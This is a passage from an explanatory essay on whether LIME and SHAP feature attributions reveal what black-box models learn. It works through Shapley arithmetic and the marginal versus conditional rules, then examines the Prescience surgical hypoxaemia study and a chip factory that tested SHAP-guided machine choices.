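# Can explanations of a black-box model recover what it has learned, and can they replace expert judgement?

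## What a feature attribution says about a prediction

A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input to a predictive model, measuring how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Researchers devised attribution methods for black boxes, which are models whose workings users cannot follow because they are too complex or because the owner hides them. The two most widely used methods are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). A model sometimes predicts an outcome better than the doctors, engineers or managers who use it, which suggests that it has learned a regularity they do not know. Attributions therefore appeal not only as a way to check software but also as a possible way to identify that regularity. Whether they can identify it depends on what the numbers mean, which takes a little arithmetic to work out.

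### Models, features and held-out data

A model in this sense is a function fitted to past data. For example, a hospital might have records of ten thousand operations, each listing features such as the patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and an outcome, such as whether a complication followed. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a function until its output comes close to the recorded outcomes. The hospital can then enter a new patient's features to get a predicted risk. If the function is a simple weighted sum, a person can inspect the weights, but nobody can do the same with a random forest, which averages the output of hundreds of decision trees, or with a neural network that has millions of weights.

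A close fit to the training records is little evidence that a model will predict new cases well. Scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a guide to a widely used software library, points out that a model that repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly on them and fail on anything new, a problem called overfitting. Researchers guard against it by scoring the model on held-out data, which they set aside before training. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the complication above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

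But held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of the held-out posts but only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, which is close to chance. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism group. When the researchers removed many such features by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts and rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing between the two models by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages.

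### LIME: a straight line near one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) only has to run a model on inputs that LIME generates, and needs no access to the model's internals. It relies on the idea that a complicated function may look roughly like a straight line close enough to a single point.

For a text classifier the procedure runs as follows. LIME describes the document by the words it contains, each of which it can switch off. It makes several thousand altered copies, deleting a random selection of words from each, and runs the black box on every copy. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original document. Finally it fits a linear formula, limited to a handful of words, that reproduces the black box's outputs as well as possible on the weighted copies. In symbols, LIME picks the linear formula g that minimises the sum, over all copies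 z, of

π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²),

where f is the black box, D(z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as local. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A positive coefficient on "Posting" means that, among these copies, the presence of the word pushed the output towards atheism. For photographs LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

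An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model does, whether or not the model is right about the world. To test LIME's faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models simple enough that they could look up which features each prediction really used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. That is encouraging, but nobody can run the same check on the models people need LIME for. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a black box is strongly non-linear even very close to a case, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated a further source of uncertainty, which is that the explanation depends partly on which random copies LIME draws.

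LIME is good at exposing a bad model to people who know the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the patches LIME highlighted, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The highlighting was faithful to the classifier, but the students had to know for themselves that snow is not part of a wolf.

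### The Shapley value and SHAP

SHAP uses a 1953 result from game theory. Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, when each player's usefulness depends on who else is taking part. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats features as the players and a prediction as the payoff. Others had done this earlier, but this is the version that became widely used.

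The calculation needs a quantity v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Start with no features known and reveal them one at a time in some order. Credit each feature with the change in v at the moment of its arrival. A different order would give different credits, so average over every possible order. For M features there are M! orders, and the Shapley value of feature i is

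φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all the orders and S stands for the features that come before i in each.

Within any one order the changes lead step by step from the output with nothing known to the output with everything known. They must therefore add up to the whole distance, and so must their averages:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = prediction − average prediction.

If a hospital's model predicts a 10% risk on average and 25% for a particular patient, the SHAP values for that patient total 15 percentage points. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has this property and two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three properties. But with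 one particular choice of weights and no limit on the number of features, LIME's regression yields exactly the Shapley values. SHAP software uses this regression, and samples combinations of features when there are too many to try them all.

Much of SHAP's authority comes from its uniqueness proof. The proof determines how to divide the credit once the value function v is fixed, but it does not determine what v should be or how the shares may be used.

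A model with two inputs is enough to show the trouble. Let

f = 2a + 4ab,

take a = b = 0 as the baseline, and explain the case a = b = 1. The baseline here is a single reference case instead of an average, so a feature that is not yet known simply sits at 0. The model's output is 0 with nothing known, 2 with only a known, 0 with only b known, and 6 with both.

| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to b |
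|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2 | 4 |
| b, then a | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 2 |

The attributions are 4 for a and 2 for b, which add up to the prediction of 6. Setting b back to 0 while a stays at 1 lowers the prediction from 6 to 2, a fall of 4, which is twice b's attribution. Setting only a back to 0 lowers the prediction by 6, although a's attribution is 4. The two falls total 10, even though the prediction is only 6 above the baseline, because each removes the joint term 4ab, which needs both inputs. The Shapley value splits that term equally between a and b. This is a sensible way to divide credit, but it wrongly forecasts what the model will do when somebody changes one input, even with no error in the model or the computation.

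The choice of baseline matters just as much. The same prediction is 4 above the output at a = 1, b = 0, and b receives all 4 when that is the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the simpler function x₁x₂ to show this. Each input gets one half when the baseline is (0, 0), while the second input gets everything when it is (1, 0), and both attributions are correct for their own baselines.

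The gap between attribution and effect also appears in models fitted to patient data. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, took a model that predicts heart disease and plotted the SHAP value for age against age, for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The SHAP values rose with age, but the predicted risk fell with age when they varied only this patient's age in the model. A doctor who saw only the plot would naturally conclude that the model would rate this patient as a higher risk if he or she were older. The plot shows only the share of the prediction credited to age, and changing age can also change the shares credited to other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

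The plot and the prediction are guaranteed to move together only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions that each use one feature, with no term like 4ab, and few black boxes are additive. Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies a SHAP plot should print a band beside it showing how much the prediction actually changes as the feature varies, so that a wide band warns readers not to rely on the plot. That seems the right remedy for this particular mistake, and it gives the work to the supplier, who can run the model, rather than to the doctor, who often cannot.

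### Two ways of removing a feature

In the worked example, removing a feature meant setting it to 0. SHAP instead averages the model's output over values the missing feature might have had. Two rules for drawing those values are in use. Suppose a model takes height and weight, and SHAP treats a patient's weight as missing but keeps his height of 190 cm. One rule draws weights from all patients, regardless of height, so it can pair 190 cm with 45 kg. The other draws weights only from patients of about that height. Statisticians call the results marginal and conditional Shapley values, respectively.

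The two rules agree if the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how much they can differ otherwise. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½.

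| | Drawn independently (marginal) | Drawn given the other (conditional) |
|---|---|---|
| Output, nothing known | ½ | ½ |
| Output, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output, only x₂ known | ½ | 1 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to x₁ | ½ | ¼ |
| Attribution to x₂ | 0 | ¼ |

The conditional rule gives x₂ a credit of a quarter, although the model never uses x₂. This credit comes from the row where only x₂ is known. Under the conditional rule, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, which the model does use, so x₂ gets credit for information about x₁.

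Janzing and colleagues regard this as a plain defect and the marginal rule as correct. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in a paper on *shapr*, a software package for conditional values, take the opposite view. The marginal rule runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, where no training data constrained its output. The conditional rule has a practical weakness too, because it requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found its results highly sensitive to sparse data. Sources also disagree on which version is the normal one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Jullum and colleagues report that almost all the available software computes only the marginal version. The disagreement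 comes partly from Lundberg and Lee, who defined SHAP with the conditional rule and then assumed independent features to make it computable. A SHAP plot with no further details probably shows marginal values.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the question. They fitted a linear model to survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference (AUC 0.772). They did not give the model body mass index, so the marginal SHAP values for it were zero, but the conditional values were not, because body mass index is correlated with the features the model did have. Someone auditing the formula would call the nonzero values a mistake, but they might be useful to someone worried that a model is using permitted features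 as a stand-in for a forbidden one.

Two further experiments in the same paper support this division of labour, though less strongly than they seem to. In one, Chen and colleagues used a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the feature with the highest attribution. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. But the model was linear, and in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is by definition the change in output from resetting that feature to its average, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better.

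In the other experiment, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus random noise. They fitted a type of linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking did, because it spread credit across each group. Switching to a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes gave a similar improvement with ordinary marginal values, and took seconds instead of six hours. The simulated response had no unmeasured causes, which cannot be assumed for real tumours. A gene can also get credit under the conditional rule merely because it is correlated with one that matters.

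### Three readings of one number

Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from people's purchases, and cigarette lighters receive a high attribution. The same number can be read as a claim about the model, the data, or the effect of acting. The claim about the model is that it uses lighter purchases and would compute its output differently without them. The claim about the data is that people who buy lighters get lung cancer more often. Both are true in this example. The claim about acting is that fewer people would fall ill if they stopped buying lighters. This is false because smoking, a confounder, leads to both lighter purchases and cancer.

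The readings can differ in other ways too. The newsgroup classifier used the word "Posting", which was associated with atheism in that collection of messages, but the association was worthless on web pages. Body mass index can be correlated with mortality yet play no part in a model that never received it. Something may also change an outcome while the model makes little use of it, a possibility that *CAS* (2026), a proposal for causal attribution scores, raises against both LIME and SHAP. Suppose a tablet prevents strokes solely by lowering blood pressure. A model that has the patient's current blood pressure can predict just as well without using information about the tablet. The marginal attribution to the tablet would then be zero, and a doctor would be wrong to conclude from this that the tablet was useless.

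Researchers often treat a feature attribution, which describes how features relate to a model's prediction, as evidence of how those features relate to the actual outcome. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers in business research that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% of them treated the explanation as evidence about the data, though the share was lower in leading journals, at 16.1%. The shift is easy to miss, as when an author writes that positive SHAP values show a "facilitative effect" on customer satisfaction, when they show a higher predicted satisfaction.

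Many papers call marginal SHAP values "interventional", which adds to the confusion because the word suggests that the values show the effects of acting in the world. The intervention is a change to the numbers fed into the software. Janzing and colleagues distinguished a person's true features from the inputs a program receives, and claimed causation only from those inputs to the program's output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adopted a separate name for attributions that try to account for causes in the world, because "interventional" was already in use for the narrower meaning.

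Switching to the conditional rule does not help either. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of a model that includes education and age. Under the conditional rule, learning that a person has a degree shifts the likely values of their age, even though getting a degree does not change how old someone is. The marginal rule avoids this error but ignores all knock-on effects, including the real ones that a degree has on a person's life. Basing a claim about action on either kind of SHAP value requires an added account of what causes what, and Sarpong and Commey observe that authors rarely state the assumptions this involves.

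Each reading also needs a different check. Anyone who can run the model can test a claim about what it uses, within limits that later proofs have made precise. A claim about association needs fresh data, preferably from another source. A claim about what would change the outcome needs an experiment, or enough knowledge of the causes to replace one. This last kind of claim matters most to a doctor choosing a treatment or a refused borrower seeking recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a better decision. The cases that follow, from operating theatres to chess, test whether what a model uses is also associated with the outcome, and whether changing it would change the outcome.

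## Low blood oxygen during surgery: a model that predicted better than anaesthetists

People who hope to learn from a black box usually reason that if the model predicts new cases better than experts do, it must use information that the experts miss. They conclude that an accurate explanation of the model should reveal that information.

The first claim can be measured, and researchers have confirmed it in many fields. It is less certain that better predictions mean the experts missed information. A model may do better because it uses a regularity that nobody had noticed, or because it weighs familiar facts more consistently than a busy person can. If consistency is its only advantage, even a perfect explanation will list facts the experts already had. If the model has found a new regularity, the explanation may still not present it in a form that anyone can recognise or use.

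### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before black-box models became a concern. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training, return to crime or recovery from mental illness. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly every study, often with less information.

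In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes described studies in which researchers fitted a linear formula to an expert's past judgements instead of to the outcomes. The formula still predicted the outcomes better than the expert did, because it applied the same policy every time. Formulas with random weights also predicted better than the experts on average, provided each weight had the right sign. Such a formula cannot contain a discovery, because people chose the variables and the signs of their weights, and the rest is random.

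Meehl also recognised that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he has just broken his leg. The colleague should ignore the formula, which cannot take account of a fact that nobody entered. In practice, though, experts overrule formulas too often, and lose accuracy by making exceptions that the facts do not justify.

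Current diagnostic systems score much higher than doctors, but it is still hard to identify why. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The method comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or system asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model releases the findings on request. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients.

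This is strong evidence of better diagnosis, but it does not show that the system has found anything new to medicine. A language model trained on vast amounts of text may draw on descriptions of rare diseases that a generalist has never met but a specialist sees every month. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the comparison was with general physicians, so we cannot tell from it whether the system found something new or used what specialists already know.

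### How Prescience worked

Prescience, an older system, can be examined more closely because its developers tested the experts, the model, and the experts with the model's help, and published what the explanations contained. It predicts hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, in patients under general anaesthesia. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, developed it with anaesthetists in Seattle. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) described the system, and a journal published the work in 2018.

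Low blood oxygen, or hypoxaemia, can damage the heart and brain. Anaesthetists watch for it with a pulse oximeter, a sensor that estimates the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The reading is normally in the high nineties, and Lundberg and colleagues counted 92% or below as hypoxaemia. The sensor shows a fall only after it has begun, so a forecast even a few minutes ahead would give the anaesthetist time to act.

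The training data came from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals between 2012 and 2014. The data included age, weight, diagnosis, free-text notes, and minute-by-minute readings from the patient monitor and the anaesthesia machine. Lundberg and colleagues summarised each stream of readings with moving averages, some dominated by the last few seconds and others by the last several minutes. This gave almost 4,000 features. They trained two models, one to predict before an operation whether hypoxaemia would occur at any point during it, and the other to predict during the operation whether hypoxaemia would occur in the next five minutes.

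Both models used gradient-boosted trees. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to the data, then repeatedly fits another tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the total. The model for use during surgery used 1,242 trees and was trained on about eight million moments.

For the explanations, Lundberg and colleagues used marginal Shapley values, which they calculated on the logarithm of the odds. Contributions that add up on a logarithmic scale multiply on the ordinary one, so a display could present a patient's risk as a product:

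0.75 (normal pulse) × 1.4 (low tidal volume) × 1.9 (high body mass index) × 1.2 (everything else) ≈ 2.4.

Tidal volume is the amount of gas the patient breathes out in one breath. In this example, the odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times their typical level, and the display divides the increase among a few named factors.

Lundberg and colleagues also checked these attributions against a simpler calculation, in which they replaced one feature with typical values and recorded how much the model's output changed. The two methods agreed well for carbon dioxide in the breath (R² = 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) and inspired oxygen (R² = 0.81), so the explanations seem to have been reasonably faithful to the model for at least those two features.

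### The test against five anaesthetists

Five practising anaesthetists reviewed recorded operations on a web page that showed the electronic data available up to a given moment. They used a slider to estimate the patient's risk relative to normal for 198 patients about to have surgery and for 523 moments during operations. Each doctor had Prescience's help on about half of the cases and no help on the rest, so nobody judged the same case twice.

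| AUC | Before surgery | During surgery, next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

In predictions made before surgery, the unaided doctors did only a little better than guessing. Prescience helped them a great deal, but they would have done better still by copying its estimate. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that doctors who departed from the model's estimate were more likely to be wrong than right.

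That conclusion follows from the definition of the AUC, which is the share of random pairs ranked correctly when each pair has one patient who became hypoxaemic and one who did not. The doctors could have ranked about 83 of 100 pairs correctly by copying the model's estimate. They ranked 76 correctly, so their adjustments made about seven more pairs wrong than they corrected. During surgery, the net loss was about three pairs per 100.

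This supports a slightly narrower claim than the paper's. The doctors' adjustments made the predictions worse on balance, but each patient belongs to many pairs, so a few badly misjudged patients could produce the same scores as many small mistakes. The scores also cannot distinguish poor judgement from imprecise use of a slider.

The 0.66 does not describe anaesthetists' performance over a whole operation, because the test used only selected moments. For the moments during surgery, Lundberg and colleagues kept only cases in which the oxygen reading had stayed at 95% or above for ten minutes and then either dropped to hypoxaemic levels within five minutes or stayed high for ten more. The University of Washington said in its 2018 announcement of the journal article that the team had deliberately chosen cases that would be hard to predict. That is a reasonable choice, since nobody needs software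 to notice that a reading is already falling.

The doctors were also working from records, without a patient in front of them. Before the test, four anaesthetists had listed what they look for during surgery, and one mentioned a kinked tube, a mucus plug, a head-down position and a surgeon pushing on the lung. Someone in the operating theatre can see or hear about most of these immediately, while a stored record may show them late or not at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Prescience predicted low blood oxygen from electronic records better than the doctors did, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform a doctor who can also see what is happening in the theatre.

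### What the explanations added

The doctors who had help saw the risk estimate and its explanation together, and no group saw the estimate alone, so the study does not show that the explanations caused the rise from 0.60 to 0.76. A doctor who trusted the estimate could have reached 0.83 without any explanation. The explanations may have persuaded sceptical doctors to move closer to the model's estimate, or given confident doctors reasons to disagree with it, and the design cannot separate these effects.

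Later research in anaesthesia has not filled this gap. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed the field in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* and found no prospective trial that compared patients' outcomes around surgery when a model was used with explanations and when the same model was used alone. They also note that doctors already use devices whose workings they cannot see, such as depth-of-anaesthesia monitors, when there is enough evidence of benefit.

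The explanations might still have taught the doctors something about hypoxaemia, whatever their effect on the scores, but most of what they contained was familiar. Before surgery, high body mass index, greater age and a worse general health rating raised the predicted risk. During surgery, the recent oxygen readings mattered most, and tidal volume and exhaled carbon dioxide also contributed. Lundberg and colleagues compared the model's ranking of features with the anaesthetists' own lists and found reasonable agreement. They fairly took this as reassurance about the model, but the agreement also limits how much the explanations could add to what experts already believe.

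If the model used mostly familiar signals, its advantage must have come largely from how it used them. Lundberg and colleagues trained another model to imitate the doctors' unaided estimates, much as in the studies Dawes described, and compared its features with those of Prescience. Prescience depended heavily on recent patterns in the oxygen readings. The doctors' estimates appeared to depend about as much on other signals, such as exhaled carbon dioxide and airway pressure. The anaesthetists had ranked blood oxygen first in their combined list, so they knew which signal was most important but gave it too little weight, at least in these cases. The comparison is rough because the imitation model was trained on only a few hundred estimates, but it fits Dawes's account better than the idea that Prescience had made a hidden discovery.

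The results for predictions made before surgery support the same conclusion. On that task, gradient boosting was only slightly better than a linear model when Lundberg and colleagues compared them on held-out operations, yet Prescience had its largest lead over the doctors there. A linear model, whose weights anyone can inspect, could probably have achieved most of that lead without a black box or a method for explaining one. During surgery, where there were millions of moments to learn from, gradient boosting did much better than the linear model, so if Prescience did learn subtle regularities, it more likely learned them from that task.

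Some findings went beyond the anaesthetists' lists. Eye operations carried a lower predicted risk, although many of the patients are old and have other illnesses, and operations on fractures carried a slightly higher one. The model also quantified known tendencies. For example, predicted risk began to rise at a body mass index of about 26 and had more than doubled by 50. Such figures could help a hospital plan staffing and equipment. They are still associations from two hospitals, and one of the influential features before surgery was which hospital the patient was in. Lundberg and colleagues put this down to one of them being a major trauma centre. That feature helped predict cases within the data but would not help at a third hospital.

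### What the anaesthetists knew and the records left out

The anaesthetists' combined ranking of the most important risk factors before surgery put lung disease second and asthma fourth, but neither was important in Prescience. A reader who took the attributions as medical knowledge might conclude that doctors overrate both conditions.

The real reason for the low score, given in a footnote, was that the hospitals' anaesthesia records captured lung disease and asthma poorly. A model cannot make much use of a feature that is missing or unreliable in its data, so a faithful attribution correctly gives that feature little credit. It took people who knew both the medicine and the database to recognise that record-keeping was the cause. There would have been no reason to look for the omission without the anaesthetists' list.

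Lung disease is close to one of Meehl's broken legs. An anaesthetist who has just heard a patient wheezing has information that Prescience may lack, and has good reason to raise its estimate. But the experiment could hardly test the value of such knowledge, because the doctors in it saw only the electronic data. If lung disease was poorly recorded, they were probably missing it too. The finding that doctors lost accuracy when they departed from the model therefore applies to departures based on the same records, not to those based on something learned at the bedside.

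Prescience outperformed the doctors by a wide margin despite lacking two of the factors they considered most important, so these omissions are only limited evidence in the doctors' favour. Better records of lung disease would presumably improve the model further, and Lundberg and colleagues proposed to include more detailed medical histories. Experts were needed to identify the missing variable, a task Dawes also left to them, but once it is in the data a model may well weigh it better than they do.

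### From a risk factor to a treatment

Prescience was meant to help doctors prevent hypoxaemia, so they need to know what would happen if they changed something. Lundberg and colleagues assumed that anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events, and estimated that with Prescience they might anticipate 30%, which would mean anticipating 2.4 million more a year in the United States. They also said that about 20% of the predicted risk was based on drugs and machine settings that the anaesthetist controls, and that a large portion of these events may therefore be preventable.

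The second step does not follow, because the share of predicted risk attributed to controllable settings does not determine how many events correcting those settings would prevent. Suppose the settings account for 20% of the predicted risk in every patient who becomes hypoxaemic. If each event required both weak lungs and a poor setting, correcting the settings would prevent all of the events. If the settings were instead the anaesthetist's response to a patient already in difficulty, correcting them might prevent none.

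The University of Washington's announcement said that Prescience could help doctors "anticipate and prevent" 2.4 million more cases, but in the preprint that number referred only to anticipation. The announcement also quoted Monica Vavilala, an anaesthetist and co-author, who hoped that knowing which aspect was causing the problem would let doctors deal with it first. However, the measurement that changed the prediction may not be the cause of the problem.

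The model's predicted risk of low blood oxygen rose when exhaled carbon dioxide fell below 35 mmHg. Lundberg and colleagues offered several possible reasons. The patient may be getting too little air, perhaps because of a blocked airway. The ventilator may be moving too much air and washing carbon dioxide out. Or the patient may have a chronic lung disease that affects both carbon dioxide and oxygen. Too little air calls for more ventilation or a clear airway, too much air calls for less ventilation, and the anaesthetist cannot cure a chronic disease during the operation. The explanation would attribute the same risk to carbon dioxide in all three cases, so the anaesthetist still has to diagnose the cause.

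Inspired oxygen looks more promising, because the anaesthetist sets it directly. Lundberg and colleagues varied the model's input for the proportion of oxygen in the patient's breathing gas and left the other features as recorded. Predicted risk rose when the proportion fell below 40%. They suggested that routinely keeping it at about 30%, compared with 21% in ordinary air, may harm patients.

But predicted risk also rose at high oxygen levels. A doctor who took that part of the curve as advice would avoid giving a lot of oxygen to patients in danger of having too little. Lundberg and colleagues thought confounding could explain the rise, presumably because anaesthetists give the most oxygen to the patients they worry about most.

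That explanation is plausible, but doctors' choices could distort the results at low oxygen levels as well as high ones. Anaesthetists may allow low oxygen only in their healthiest patients, in which case the model would understate its danger. Or low oxygen may have been more common in some type of operation that was risky for other reasons. Physiology makes the warning about low oxygen believable and the warning about high oxygen doubtful, but the researchers had to know that physiology already.

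Prescience predicted only hypoxaemia, so even a correct answer about hypoxaemia would not settle how much oxygen to give. Prolonged use of pure oxygen can cause parts of the lung to collapse. An observational study in *The BMJ*, which Medical Brief summarised, found that patients who received more oxygen than they needed during surgery had more kidney, heart and lung injuries, though it could not exclude confounding either. An experiment can avoid confounding by taking the choice of oxygen level away from the treating doctor. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's protocol for such an experiment, *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for anesthesia providers*, uses the calendar month to assign patients to low (21–30%), intermediate (50–65%) or high (90–100%) target ranges of oxygen.

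Another problem affects all of Prescience's predictions, including those that involve no controllable setting. The training records came from patients whose anaesthetists were already working to prevent hypoxaemia. If doctors reliably rescue a certain kind of patient, few such patients become hypoxaemic, and the model learns to give them a low risk. A doctor who became less vigilant because of that low risk could cause the hypoxaemia that the usual care had prevented. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledged that the model predicts what happens under standard care, not what happens if the anaesthetist does nothing. One remedy is to remove from the training data all cases in which a doctor intervened, but they could not reliably identify those cases. They hoped instead that the explanations would let anaesthetists notice when a prediction depended on their own actions. That may work when the action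 is recorded as a drug or a setting, but it will not work for unrecorded actions. The experiment did not test whether anaesthetists could use the explanations in this way.

### After publication

The main results seem to have stayed the same between the preprint and the journal version. The University of Washington reported improvements of 16% before surgery and 12% during it, which match the differences in AUC in the preprint (0.60 to 0.76 and 0.66 to 0.78). It also said that Prescience was not quite ready for operating rooms. The preprint called for prospective trials during live operations, but no such trial of Prescience appears to have followed. Research on the same problem has continued with past records. In the retrospective study *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) developed a model for children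 and checked it on data from outside the original source.

A trial of a different warning system shows the kind of evidence that is missing. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes how researchers randomly assigned surgical patients to standard care or to care with an algorithm that warns of low blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. The median patient spent 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure with the warnings and 32.7 minutes under standard care. Because the researchers measured this time directly, they did not have to infer from the algorithm's features how many episodes doctors might prevent.

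## A semiconductor factory: attributions tested by experiment

Engineers can run experiments in a factory that would be hard to justify in an operating theatre, because the worst outcome is some scrapped product. They can send part of a batch through one machine and part through another. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) ran such experiments at a Swiss chip factory. They used SHAP values to choose two production changes, then tested both on real wafers. Their study is a rare direct test of whether acting on an attribution improves the outcome.

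### The factory and its records

The factory, in Lenzburg, belonged to Hitachi ABB Power Grids (now Hitachi Energy) and makes high-power chips for uses such as trains and power lines. Wafers, which are thin slices of silicon, go through 200 processes in batches of 25. These processes include implantation, which adds impurities to change how the silicon conducts, and etching, which removes material from selected parts of the surface. The factory cuts each wafer into 62 chips and tests them electrically only at the end. The share that pass is the yield. A low yield shows that something went wrong, but not in which process.

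Hitachi ABB supplied records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips. Each record had 3,614 parameters, such as the average pressure in a machine, the thickness of a layer or the number of particles counted on the wafers. To keep its real yields secret, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best scored 100. The average on this scale was 82.1, with a standard deviation of 12.3, and about half the batches scored above 85.5. A long tail of bad batches pulled the average below that midpoint, and the aim was to find out where those batches had gone wrong.

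Senoner and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in Prescience, on 957 batches and tested the model on the other 240. Its predictions for those 240 were off by 6.2 units on average, compared with 9.1 for always guessing the mean. It accounted for a little under half of the variance in yield. The researchers did not ask the factory's engineers to make predictions, so the study cannot show that the model predicted better than they would have.

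### From SHAP values to a choice of machine

A SHAP value here is the number of units of predicted yield credited to one parameter in one batch. The factory needed to know which process to fix, so Senoner and colleagues combined these values in two steps. Write φⱼ(i) for the SHAP value of parameter j in batch i, and n for the number of batches. The importance of a parameter is its average SHAP value, ignoring the sign:

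Φⱼ = (1/n) · Σᵢ |φⱼ(i)|.

The "process importance" of process k is the total over all the parameters measured in that process:

Θₖ = Σ Φⱼ, for every j belonging to process k.

If the signs were kept, a pressure reading that adds 3 units to the prediction for one batch and subtracts 3 for another would average to zero, even though it helps explain why the batches differ. But ignoring the signs means that a process can score highly even when two of its parameters offset each other in every batch. Process importance therefore shows how strongly the model's predictions respond to a process's measurements, but not which way to change those measurements.

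Of the 200 processes, 159 had an importance below 0.1. Implantation process 25 had the highest importance, 4.18, followed by etching process 166 at 2.30. Six of the ten most important parameters belonged to implantation process 25. Senoner and colleagues selected just these two processes because chips are expensive to make and the company had agreed to test only two changes.

They now had two processes to improve but no action to take, because the parameters in both were measurements that nobody could set directly. The engineers suggested that the readings might depend on which machine had done the work. The factory could use any of three machines for process 25 and any of four for process 166, and it could change the routing to give one machine priority.

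To compare the machines, Senoner and colleagues went back to the SHAP values and this time kept the signs. For each machine q, they took the set B of batches that had passed through it, added up the SHAP values of all the parameters in process k for each batch, and averaged the totals:

Ψ = (1/|B|) · Σ (over batches i in B) Σ (over parameters j in process k) φⱼ(i).

| Process | Machine | Average attribution (units of normalised yield) |
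|---|---|---|
| 25, implantation | QI613 | −13.40 |
| | QI614 | −11.42 |
| | QI615 | +2.40 |
| 166, etching | QP211 | −0.86 |
| | QP212 | +1.57 |
| | QP232 | −12.54 |
| | QP233 | −13.48 |

The calculation favoured QI615 and QP212. The company confirmed that giving them priority would not create a bottleneck, because the other machines could work on different processes.

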